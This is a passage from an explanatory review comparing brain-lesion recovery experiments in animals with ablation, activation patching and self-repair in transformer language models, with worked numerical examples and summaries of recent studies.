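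However, the evidence comes from two different groups of birds. The birds with HVC recordings still had Nif on the other side and resumed singing after about an hour, so they had both a possible substitute and some practice. The birds that lost Nif on both sides had neither, and nobody recorded from their HVC. The homeostasis explanation assumes that HVC recovered in the same way in both groups.

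The case is weaker for the rats. According to Scientific American, the researchers reasoned that the brain cannot switch to another circuit without practice. But if the motor cortex and a deeper structure had both stored the skill, the deeper structure could have taken over as soon as it recovered from the shock. On Otchy and colleagues' definition, the motor cortex would not be instructive, because its information was available elsewhere. The rat might still have normally used its motor cortex for the skill.

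Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They trained mice to lick when they saw a faint pattern on a screen, and made neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to light by falling silent. For six days they silenced V1 on a third of the trials. For another six days they silenced it throughout each session, leaving it active the rest of the time. They then returned to silencing it on a third of the trials. The possible explanations predict different results:

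| Explanation of any recovery | Some trials | Whole sessions | Some trials again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and the area it supports has adjusted | Impaired | Recovers | No effect |
| V1 is instructive, but the mouse has permanently relearned the task without it | Impaired | Recovers | No effect |
| V1 is the default source, and the mouse uses another only while V1 is unavailable | Impaired | Recovers | Impaired again |

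The 13 mice did much worse at first when V1 was silent, then recovered substantially while it was silent for whole sessions. It is unclear how complete the recovery was on the first full day, because the text and a figure legend give conflicting P values. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on only some trials, the deficit returned. By the end of this stage, it was about as large as before the recovery (P = 0.44 for the difference).

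Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is normally instructive and that mice can temporarily rely on something else. Alternatively, the area V1 supports might have adjusted during each long session and reverted afterwards. If so, the mice should have done badly at the start of every long session, but their hit rate in the first fifth was about the same as at the end of the previous session. This check could miss a very quick adjustment, because the first fifth lasted about 11 minutes and the light came on before the session began. But the adjustment would have had to become quicker with experience, since the mice did not clearly improve during the half-session of continuous silencing on the day before the long sessions began.

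The mice may have recovered because the silencing was incomplete, and this explanation is harder to rule out. In recordings from three mice, continuous light reduced V1's firing by 76%, so the mice might have learned to use the weak signal that remained. The permanent lesions are partial evidence against this, because seven mice also recovered much, but not all, of their ability after the researchers removed their V1. But the lesions also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends visual signals to V1, so the lasting deficit may not be due to the loss of V1 alone.

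A returning deficit is evidence against a permissive role, but lasting recovery would be weaker evidence for one, because the mice might have permanently relearned the task. Quintana and colleagues sometimes treat lasting recovery as the sign of a permissive area, although their own account of relearning predicts it too. They also use "instructive" more loosely than Otchy and colleagues do. In the stricter sense, V1 is not instructive if another area can supply the information a mouse needs to detect a pattern, even if the mouse normally depends on V1.

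Other recoveries do look like takeovers. *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* describes three monkeys that lost V1 on one side and could not accurately direct their eyes to targets in the affected half of their vision. They regained the ability within a few months, with help from the parietal cortex. The speed of recovery alone does not show whether another area has taken over. Quintana and colleagues cite mice that recovered a whisker task about two days after losing the relevant area of cortex, as quickly as the finches regained their songs, but the mice needed experience with the task. Withholding practice is therefore more informative than timing recovery, although it cannot rule out that another area was ready to substitute before the damage.

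Recovery can also leave the surviving circuit working differently. In another experiment on zebra finches, researchers used a virus to permanently silence inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' songs began to break down within days and stayed severely degraded for weeks, but after about 70 days they closely resembled the originals. Destroying LMAN, a cluster of neurons that young birds need to learn their songs, did not prevent recovery in three birds, so the adults were not simply relearning their songs the way they first learned them. The birds kept singing throughout, though, so practice may have helped.

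Even after the songs returned, neurons in HVC fired less than normal and those in RA, the next cluster in the song pathway, fired more. A normal-sounding song is therefore not enough to establish that the circuit behind it has returned to normal. The researchers recorded this activity in the dark while the birds were not singing, so the recordings cannot show how the circuit produced the restored song.

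## What ablation and patching assume about a network

An ablation in a network with fixed weights is always an acute lesion, closer to silencing the songbird area Nif with a drug than to destroying it and waiting. The finches recovered within days of losing Nif, but the network cannot adjust, so repeated runs give the same impaired output.

### What frozen weights guarantee

The claim that damage adds nothing new is safer for networks than for patients, because a network with frozen weights cannot grow a component or a connection. But an ablation still puts another value in place of the one it removes. If a researcher replaces a head's output with its average, the later layers receive that average as if the head had computed it. In activation patching, the researcher inserts information from another input. Some replacements may also activate a hidden pathway, a route through the network that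 is inactive on ordinary inputs.

The claim that the change stays local holds for the weights but usually not for the activity, because later components take the altered residual stream as input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so ablating a head in the first layer can alter the input of all 132 heads in the layers above.

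The surviving components work as before in the sense that each still follows the rule set by its weights. But each applies that rule to a different input, so its output may change. A head that normally attends most to the subject of a sentence may attend most to another word once the signal that marked the subject is gone.

Unlike in M.P.'s case, a researcher studying a network knows both the normal system and the lesion exactly, but still has to infer what the component was doing in the intact run. The difference between the two runs is only indirect evidence of that.

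In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly compare ablation with the songbird experiments. When attention heads in a language model are ablated, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. They conclude that a measured effect reflects both the target and how the rest of the system reacts.

In their finch example, the reaction of the rest of the system exaggerated the importance of Nif, but it makes ablated heads look less important than they are, because other heads cover for them. So knowing that the rest of the system reacts does not tell a researcher whether the measured effect is too large or too small. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not. If a head encodes whether the subject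 is singular or plural, for example, corrupting it should turn "are" into "is" but should not change which verb the network prefers.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) start from interventionism, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while every other variable stays the same. Ordinary ablation does not hold the other variables fixed. The researcher sets one component and lets all the later ones respond, so the result combines the component's direct contribution with the effects of its absence on the others.

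Even an accurate measurement shows only that a component matters, not what it does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises studies that stop there, and finds the same habit in research on the brain. It cites work on a GPT model where finding the layers that carry a fact did not mean that editing those layers would change the fact effectively.

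### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define the effect of an intervention as the network's score on the intact run minus its score after the replacement. With the logit difference as the score, and v as the value that replaces the component's output, this becomes:

effect(v) = logit difference of the intact network − logit difference with the component set to v

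A positive effect means the component was helping the network choose the right answer, compared with v, and a negative effect means the network does better with v.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes several choices for v. Zero ablation sets v to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error.

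Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network's logit difference is max(0, output − 3). When the component outputs 6, the intact network's logit difference is 3.

Suppose a component outputs 6 and the logit difference is 3. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference to 0, so its effect is 3. Mean ablation replaces the 6 with 5, which lowers the logit difference to 2, so its effect is 1. Resampling puts in another 6 half the time, which changes nothing, and a 4 the other half, which lowers the logit difference to 1 and has an effect of 2. The average effect of resampling is therefore 1.

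Zero ablation measures how much performance the network loses if the component contributes nothing. The loss here is 3, but only a third of it concerns this input. Changing the component's output from 6 to its average of 5 lowers performance by 1, and changing it from 5 to 0 lowers performance by another 2. Mean ablation measures only the first drop, which is how much the network gains because the component responded to this input instead of giving its usual output. Resampling measures the effect of replacing the component's output with its output on some other input. That effect averages 1, but each replacement lowers performance by either 0 or 2.

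*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. This is close to the distinction between permissive and instructive areas. A component that output 5 on every input would carry no information, but zero ablation would give it an effect of 2 because the network relies on that constant 5. Mean ablation would give it an effect of 0. Nif, which seems to be permissive for adult song, would resemble this component. Muscimol works more like zero ablation, and neuroscientists have no easy way to replace an area's signals with their average.

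The results look different again when the researcher averages over all inputs:

| Replacement | Effect when the output is 6 | Effect when the output is 4 | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Resampling (4 or 6) | 1 on average | −1 on average | 0 |

Mean ablation and resampling raise the logit difference on inputs where the component outputs 4 and lower it on the others, so the changes cancel on average. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the component did nothing, although it accounts for all the variation in the network's answers. This is one reason to test a component on inputs where it should push in a known direction, such as sentences with plural subjects.

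Mean ablation and resampling agree here because the logit difference rises in a straight line as the component's output goes from 4 to 6. The bend at 3 doesn't matter, since the component never outputs anything that low. If the component instead outputs 0 or 6, with an average of 3, the two methods disagree. On an input where it outputs 6, mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so the effect is 3. Resampling has an effect of 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 1.5 on average.

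If the aim is to stay as close as possible to the intact logit differences of 0 and 3, optimal ablation would use 4.5 as the constant here instead of 3. This gives a logit difference of 1.5 on every input, midway between them. The remaining damage then can't be blamed on a badly chosen constant. However, the component never produces either 3 or 4.5. Resampling uses only real outputs, but it can combine them with activity from a different input in ways that never occur naturally.

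Researchers who use averages also have to choose what to average over. To study verb agreement, they could average a head's output over sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". Ablation would then remove information about number and keep whatever the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. An average over unrelated text would remove both, and the effect would probably be larger, but researchers would learn no more about number.

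### How much the choice of value changes the findings

By 2024, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Zhang and Nanda had shown that patching results can vary substantially with the metric and the method, and Heimersheim and Nanda had warned that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in a particular set-up, not a complete explanation of what the model does. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how much the results depend on these choices.

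Ablating units with zero and ablating them with a mean sometimes have nearly the same effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment that used both methods on the 1% of units most involved in each of many grammatical phenomena. In models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, the losses of accuracy under the two methods had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999. For GPT-2, which much of the early work on circuits used, the correlation was only 0.541. Units in the first five families have average activations very close to zero, so the two methods replace them with almost the same value, while GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero.

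Even so, the mean-ablation results in that study are unimpressive. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for randomly chosen units. Getting similar results with different replacement values does not show that the researchers have found the right units.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which knocking out five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Knocking out five random heads lowered it by about 6%. When an effect is this large and specific, the choice of replacement value hardly matters.

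In other cases, the choice of replacement value changes the size of the effect but not the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to a group of related tasks in a model with 32 billion weights. For language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points when the neurons' activations were replaced with those from a contrasting input, 8.5 with zero and 6.2 with the mean. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points with all three methods. The neurons therefore matter more for language than for other tasks under every method, but the ratio of the losses is 49 with the contrasting input and about 10 with the mean. For two other groups of tasks, the loss under mean ablation was less than 2 points, compared with 0.6 for tasks outside the group. Reporting only the largest figures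 would make the model seem much more modular.

The choice can also change the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five small models copy a sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". An automated search for circuits kept different connections for common tokens, rare tokens and those in between, as if the models had specialised circuits.

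To check, they started with the connections that all these circuits shared and replaced the signals on all the others. They then restored the connections that were specific to one frequency band and measured the gain in accuracy, both on that band and on the rest. In a model with 160 million weights, they got these results:

- With resampling, accuracy rose by 0.304 on the same band and 0.282 on the others, a small sign of specialisation.
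- With zero ablation, it rose by 0.127 on both.

In the three largest models, the same connections raised accuracy by between 0.45 and 0.76 with resampling, and by less than 0.005 with zero ablation. How useful these connections appear therefore depends on what replaces the normal signals in the rest of the network. Zeroing so many signals probably broke the larger models too badly for a few restored connections to help. The shared connections also almost stop working under mean ablation in these models. Makou and colleagues conclude that the apparent specialisation is partly a product of the intervention.

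Isolating a circuit in this way also differs from knocking it out. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, found that results were more variable when researchers kept some heads and set the others to zero. One set of heads scored well on its own, but removing only that set did little damage. This can happen when other heads can do the same job, or when zeroing the others removes heads that were interfering.

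The number of replacements matters as well as their value. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, choosing the units whose activity varied least. To test whether the smaller network still behaved like the original, Asiaee made the same changes in both, replacing some of the remaining units' activity with their activity on another image. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee therefore argues that such a score only has meaning for a stated range of interventions, and recommends reporting results for weak and strong interventions together.

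These results do not show that zero ablation is wrong and the other methods are right. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation to test how much a model needs a group of heads at all, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs them "under complete removal". Mean ablation also hardly distinguished its groups of heads, but that is a poor reason to prefer zero ablation. If replacing a head's output with its average makes no difference, the head may not be responding to anything that matters for the task.

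### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching uses two inputs, called clean ("The keys to the cabinet") and corrupted ("The key to the cabinet"). In noising, the researcher runs the network on the clean input but replaces a component's output with its output from the corrupted input. In denoising, the researcher runs the network on the corrupted input and inserts the component's output from the clean one. Makou and colleagues describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

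The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose two components each output 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. One network needs both components, and its logit difference is max(0, sum − 3), where "sum" is the total of their outputs. Another network needs only one, and its logit difference is min(3, sum).

| Network | Both outputs clean | One clean, one corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
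| Needs both components | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either component | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the network that needs both components, corrupting one lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, but restoring one in a corrupted run has no effect, so someone who only restores corrupted runs will find no important components. In the network that needs only one of them, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the whole logit difference, so someone who only corrupts clean runs will find no important components.

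Researchers often express the result of a restoration as a fraction:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. If the difference is 3 on the clean input, −1 on the corrupted input and 2 after the restoration, the recovery is (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%.

Restoring a few heads can recover most of a behaviour even when those heads depend on others. Asiaee also tested GPT-2 small on a naming task called indirect object identification, in which the network should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John". Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour, but restoring only three recovered 96.4%. Those three are name mover heads, which act late in the network and copy a name to its output. On the clean input, earlier heads have already worked out which name to copy, so the name movers'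 outputs contain the answer. Restoring them shows that the answer passes through these heads, but not that they work it out themselves or that the other ten are unnecessary.

### Why separate effects do not add up

In both example networks above, corrupting both components has an effect of 3. But the separate effects add up to 6 in the network that needs both components, and to 0 in the network that needs only one. Adding up the effects of single ablations therefore overestimates the joint effect in the first network and misses it completely in the second.

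Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse this problem by separating a component from everything that bypasses it. A transformer always has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around every component. The component and its bypass can each be in a clean or a corrupted state, which makes four possible runs. Noising changes the component while the bypass is clean, and denoising changes it while the bypass is corrupted. The interaction is the difference between the two results:

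interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising

The interaction between the two components is 3 in the network that needs both and −3 in the network that needs either one. Noising, the usual way of ranking components, therefore measures a component's effect on its own plus an interaction that depends on the state of the rest of the network.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction when the network's output changes smoothly:

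|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in the bypass × greatest curvature

The changes are how far the component's output and the bypass each move when the clean input replaces the corrupted one. The curvature measures how far the rest of the network departs from a straight-line response. If the response is a straight line, or if either change is zero, there is no interaction. Very similar inputs produce small changes and therefore small interactions.

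Their measurements fit this. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two inputs differ by one word. It was 0.509 on the naming task, with corrupted prompts that contained three different names and no repetition, and 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium.

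Using very similar prompts would not solve the problem. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the two rankings nearly match, but that is because the experiment now tests less of what the circuit does. All four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to track the repeated name, drop out of the top 26. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so these heads presumably do much the same thing on both prompts, and replacing their output changes little.

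Noising and denoising also miss different heads. One name mover has the largest denoising effect of any head in GPT-2 small, 2.58, but its noising effect is only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but restoring them in a prompt with no repeated name does almost nothing, and only one ranks in the top 26 by denoising. Wang and colleagues had placed all ten heads in a 26-head circuit in 2023, after a search that included knocking out groups of heads together.

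The clearest result comes from comparing this circuit with the whole network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with the outputs those heads produce on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing every head did less harm than replacing only the circuit on 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts. The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been replaced. How much these heads contribute therefore depends on the circuit, because they help when it works and push towards the wrong name when it doesn't.

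A single head's effect can reverse in the same way. One head in GPT-2 small normally pushes the output toward the wrong name, so corrupting it raises the logit difference by 1.25. After the researchers ablated the name movers, corrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by 0.27.

Some networks that researchers use to test their methods don't have this difficulty. Tracr converts hand-written code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 in 99 of 129 such networks. A method that finds the right circuits in these networks could still fail in a trained network.

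Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not recommend removing the interaction from the measurements, because it shows how components depend on one another. But measuring it for every combination of components would be impossible in a large model, since even 20 components have more than a million possible sets to ablate.

Other recent experiments have found joint effects both smaller and larger than the sum of the separate ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablating five induction heads, the rest of the larger community they belong to, and the whole community. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the two partial effects added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community. One would expect this if the two parts depend on each other like links in a chain, since breaking a second link does little once the first is broken. Vaidyanathan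 and colleagues found such a chain in the naming circuit. The heads that detect the repeated name feed into others that steer the name movers away from it, and in all 36 pairs tested, each head had a smaller effect once the other was ablated.

A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects suggests redundancy instead. Hu and colleagues describe an example in mice, where activity on both sides of the brain predicts an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal because the other side could restore it. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Silencing only one side at a time would have suggested that neither was needed.

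The name movers in GPT-2 small have a similar redundancy. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating the name movers and the heads that can act as their backups, eleven heads in all, lowered the logit difference by 1.30, from 2.57. The effects of ablating the same heads one at a time add up to only 0.67, and ablating the name movers alone had an effect of about 0.28. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the individual effects.

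## Self-repair in language models after ablation

A language model with frozen weights cannot recover over several days as the finches did, but it can compensate for an ablation within a single run. If a researcher ablates a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, the heads in the last two layers respond to the altered residual stream, and their new outputs may replace part of what is missing. This does not require any component to learn or to detect the damage. For example, a head that always copies the name no earlier head has copied would compensate just by doing what it normally does.

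### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can affect the logits directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. The direct effect is the component's contribution to the logit difference with every other component's output held fixed. Researchers can calculate it from an intact run, because the final stream is a sum and they can convert each component's share into logits separately. The total effect is the change in the logit difference when they ablate the component and let later components respond.

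Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3.0 after "The keys to the cabinet", and one head has a direct effect of 2.0. If no later component responded to the ablation, the logit difference would fall to 1.0. Instead it falls to 2.4, a total drop of 0.6. Self-repair is the difference between the two effects:

self-repair = direct effect − total drop = 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4

The formula assumes that the replacement value has no direct effect of its own. It also gives only a net figure, so a result of 1.4 could mean that later components added 1.6 in compensation but lost 0.2 because they needed the head's output. The measure works best for heads near the end of the network. An early head may matter only because later heads use its output, and it would then have almost no direct effect to repair.

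### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair was first observed in the naming task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose "Mary" over "John". After finding the three name mover heads, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, checked for similar heads by ablating all three together, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers then searched the damaged network for heads with a large direct effect, and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

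*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the exchange on other prompts. Ablating the name movers raised the combined direct effect of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating them again with the backups frozen at their outputs from the intact run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been keeping it higher. This drop was only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, so other components probably offset the rest when the backups were frozen.

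Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2 small.

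McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. An ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and also deprives later layers of its output, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

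The compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more, and some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the network's top prediction, lowered it less once the layer promoting that prediction was gone. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with the depth of the ablation, and they accounted for almost all of it after ablations at layer 23 of 32.

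### Repair on ordinary text

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla study removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the results over a million tokens. They also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, since most heads matter on only a few tokens.

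Ablating many heads in the later layers of these models lowered the logit of the correct next token by less than the heads' direct effect, so the models partly repaired the damage. Repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied a great deal between heads. It also varied between tokens for the same head. For some heads in a smaller Pythia model, a large direct effect on a token hardly predicted a large drop in its logit after ablation. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

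Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Their results also mean that a researcher cannot recover a head's direct effect by multiplying its ablation effect by a constant, because no one constant holds across heads or even across tokens.

### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were repaired too, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. A head with a large direct effect usually pushes the stream in a direction that other components also favour, so removing its output makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains:

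new logit = (old divisor ÷ new divisor) × (old logit − direct effect)

If the old logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio of divisors is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5, or 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, without any component responding to the ablation.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the naming task, normalisation cannot account for the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backup heads retained about 80% of the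 growth in their ablation effects when the divisors were kept at their intact values.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activity. Some late neurons lower the logit of a token that earlier components have raised, an effect called erasure. Ablating the earlier component makes these neurons activate less, so they lower the logit less.

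A few neurons accounted for much of the self-repair on any one token. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in directions that largely cancelled out, so the erasure neurons are only part of the layer's response to ablation.

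Backup heads and erasure neurons can produce identical measurements. The table shows two ways to get the figures in the "keys" example, with each contribution given as a part of the logit difference.

| Network and state | The head | A later component | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup, intact | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| With a backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
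| With an eraser, intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| With an eraser, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In both networks, the direct effect is 2.0, the total drop is 0.6 and the self-repair is 1.4. Only the later component's contribution in the intact run distinguishes them.

### What a single ablation can hide

A total drop of 0.6 means something different in each of these networks. With an eraser, the head adds only 0.6 to the logit difference because the eraser cancels the rest of its contribution, so the ablation correctly measures the head's net effect on the output. With a backup, the head supplies two-thirds of the logit difference in the intact run, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only a fifth. In either case, the network could be using the head even if the ablation effect were small.

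Rushing and Nanda think self-repair may do limited harm to circuit research. Researchers looking for a circuit only have to decide whether each component belongs in it, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance would not change the decision. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial, as it usually was on ordinary text. It is less reassuring for narrow tasks such as the naming task, where repair was almost complete. Researchers often choose narrow tasks because their circuits are easier to find.

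Backup components are harder to find than the ones they replace. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any method that examines components one at a time in the intact network. Ablating either one alone has no effect. The difference appears only when a researcher ablates the backup and the primary component together.

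The paper turns this into a search method. The researchers ablate each head both in the intact network and after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. This success is partly due to how Wang and colleagues identified the backups, which was by their influence after the same ablation.

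In a control experiment, the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to lie at similar depths to the name movers and to harm performance on the task about as much when removed. The ranking then identified the backups only 40% of the time by the same measure, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

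The method has less support elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, which covered four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

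Leaving out the backups can even make a circuit score better on a common test. The test ablates every head outside the proposed circuit and compares the remaining logit difference with the whole model's, which was 3.56 in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Their 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of it. A simpler circuit, without the backups and the heads that push towards the wrong name, came within 0.1.

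The simpler circuit failed a stricter test that the researchers called completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compares the results. Without its name movers, the simpler circuit could no longer do the task, while the model still had its backups. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, the circuit and the model differed in logit difference by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value, so the circuit was evidently still missing some of the model's resources.

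Joint ablation does not always reveal redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. After removing each circuit, the researchers repeated the search on the remaining connections and found almost nothing that could do the job. They note that they could have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that appears only with different data.

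Redundancy can also disappear during training, so the result of an ablation can depend on when a researcher runs it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two attention heads in a very small Pythia model that help it use context to interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, ablating both heads did much more harm than ablating either one. By the end, ablating one of them did nearly as much harm as ablating both.

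### Recovery from corrupted inputs

A model can also recover when the damage is in the text it receives. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only complete sequences. They then tested the models on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. The larger model still continued the sequence correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Five existing language models with 1 to 32 billion weights also answered many questions correctly after similar damage to the wording.

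To see where the corruption mattered, they restored the clean activations at one position at a time. In the first layer of the larger number model, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models followed a similar pattern. Information from the corrupted numbers had thus passed to other positions by the later layers, so restoring the original positions no longer helped.

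Ablating up to all eight heads in a single layer of the number model hardly reduced its accuracy on corrupted sequences. Garg and Beck infer that recovery draws on the whole residual stream and does not depend on specialised heads. But they averaged this result over layers, which could hide the effect of one important layer. They also removed heads from only one layer at a time, so their experiment, like single ablations, could not detect backups in other layers.

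Garg and Beck rightly treat recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. If one number is missing from a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the rule is still clear from the others, so a model with all its components intact can work out the answer and may not need to restore anything. An ablation leaves the input complete but removes part of the model.

The experiments offer a clue about when compensation fails. Garg and Beck compared the actual change in the answer's logit with the change they would expect if the network responded linearly. The gap was about eight times as large on inputs where the model failed as on those where it recovered. Further training on half-corrupted sequences raised the corruption that the number model could tolerate from 40% to 90% and made its response more linear. They did not test whether the same holds after ablations.

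### Whether repair is a spared process or a new one

Because the weights are frozen, ablation can't create a new component or connection, but a surviving component could still behave in a way it never does in ordinary runs. Alternatively, self-repair may be the visible result of something the component was doing all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for this second view in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

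They gave four models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the signal from these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied it along a scale. At 1 the core neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it is midway between its activations on the two statements, and at −1 it has its activation on the opposite statement. They then measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict:

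contribution = own part + slope × dose

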